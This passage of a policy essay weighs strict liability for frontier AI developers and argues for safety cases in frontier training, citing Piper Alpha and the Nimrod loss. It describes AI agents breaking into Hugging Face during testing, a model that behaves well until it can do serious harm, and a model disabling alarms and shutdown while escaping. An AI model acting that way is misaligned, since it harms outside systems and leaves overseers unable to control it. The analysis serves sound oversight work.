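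Persuading a court to apply strict liability might be hard. The Restatement (Third) of Torts imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, meaning those that are not in common usage and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models may meet the first condition because few companies do it, though millions of people use the models. But a judge would also have to find that a highly significant risk remains after careful testing, which nobody can measure. A legislature could avoid this problem by imposing strict liability by statute.

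Critics of strict liability have three main replies to Weil:

- **Insolvency.** A $10 billion award would bankrupt many companies too, and anything beyond bankruptcy deters no one. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, with cover that rises with the danger. Insurers would then examine models before release, but they have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. America's nuclear industry has compulsory insurance, and Congress still capped its total liability.
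- **Causation.** Someone has to trace the harm to a particular model. That would be easy if a model broke into a company from its developer's own servers. It would be much harder if a terrorist had consulted two chatbots and a library, or if a model had hidden a flaw in software months earlier.
- **Deterrence.** The threat of damages works only if managers expect the lawsuit and care about it. A company racing to release before its rivals may accept the risk. Weil's method also needs small accidents to precede large ones, and a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do serious harm might cause none.

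Defenders of strict liability can fairly answer that negligence law has the first problem too, and usually a worse version of the second. The deterrence objection is the most serious, because the dangers that are not preceded by warning accidents are also the ones that tests are most likely to miss. Strict liability would give people harmed by a model clearer rights and give its developer good reasons to be careful. But it would not settle whether the model is safe enough to release, and no one could use it to stop a release that the developer had misjudged.

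### Safety cases

None of these remedies specifies how a developer should explain its decision to proceed. The developer could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and a regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

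OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training in September 2026. Training is a sensible stage to cover, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during internal testing. A developer might begin its safety case by claiming that a model will not harm outside systems during training. It could support this with narrower claims that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice if it found one, and that staff could shut it down before it did serious damage. It would list the evidence for each claim, such as the results of an attempted break-out by human experts, and the assumptions the claim depends on.

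This lets a critic challenge one step at a time. If each of the three barriers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one software flaw lets a model disable the alarm and the shutdown switch as it escapes, all three could fail together once in 100 attempts. A reviewer who knew little about alignment could still ask what evidence the developer had that the barriers were independent.

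A safety case also lets reviewers see when new evidence undermines the developer's argument. If OpenAI had relied on a written claim that its test environments were secure, the warning signs it missed before the Hugging Face breach would have contradicted that claim. A reviewer could then have demanded an explanation before the tests continued.

A bad safety case can give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake about the eleventh. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways the safety case could be wrong, instead of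 just checking that it is complete.

Even a perfect safety case doesn't determine how much confidence is enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives figures for this separately, in guidance that treats a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as roughly the most workers should face, and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public. Offshore operators can compare their cases with those figures because they have records of how often valves leak and helicopters crash. No regulator has set a comparable limit for training frontier models, and developers have no comparable records.

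Two regulators could read the same safety case, agree that escape was "very unlikely", and still reach opposite decisions because one would tolerate a chance of one in 1,000 and the other only one in a million. The developer could not resolve that disagreement by adding detail. A legislature or regulator would have to choose the limit and decide how good the evidence must be when nobody can measure the risk directly.
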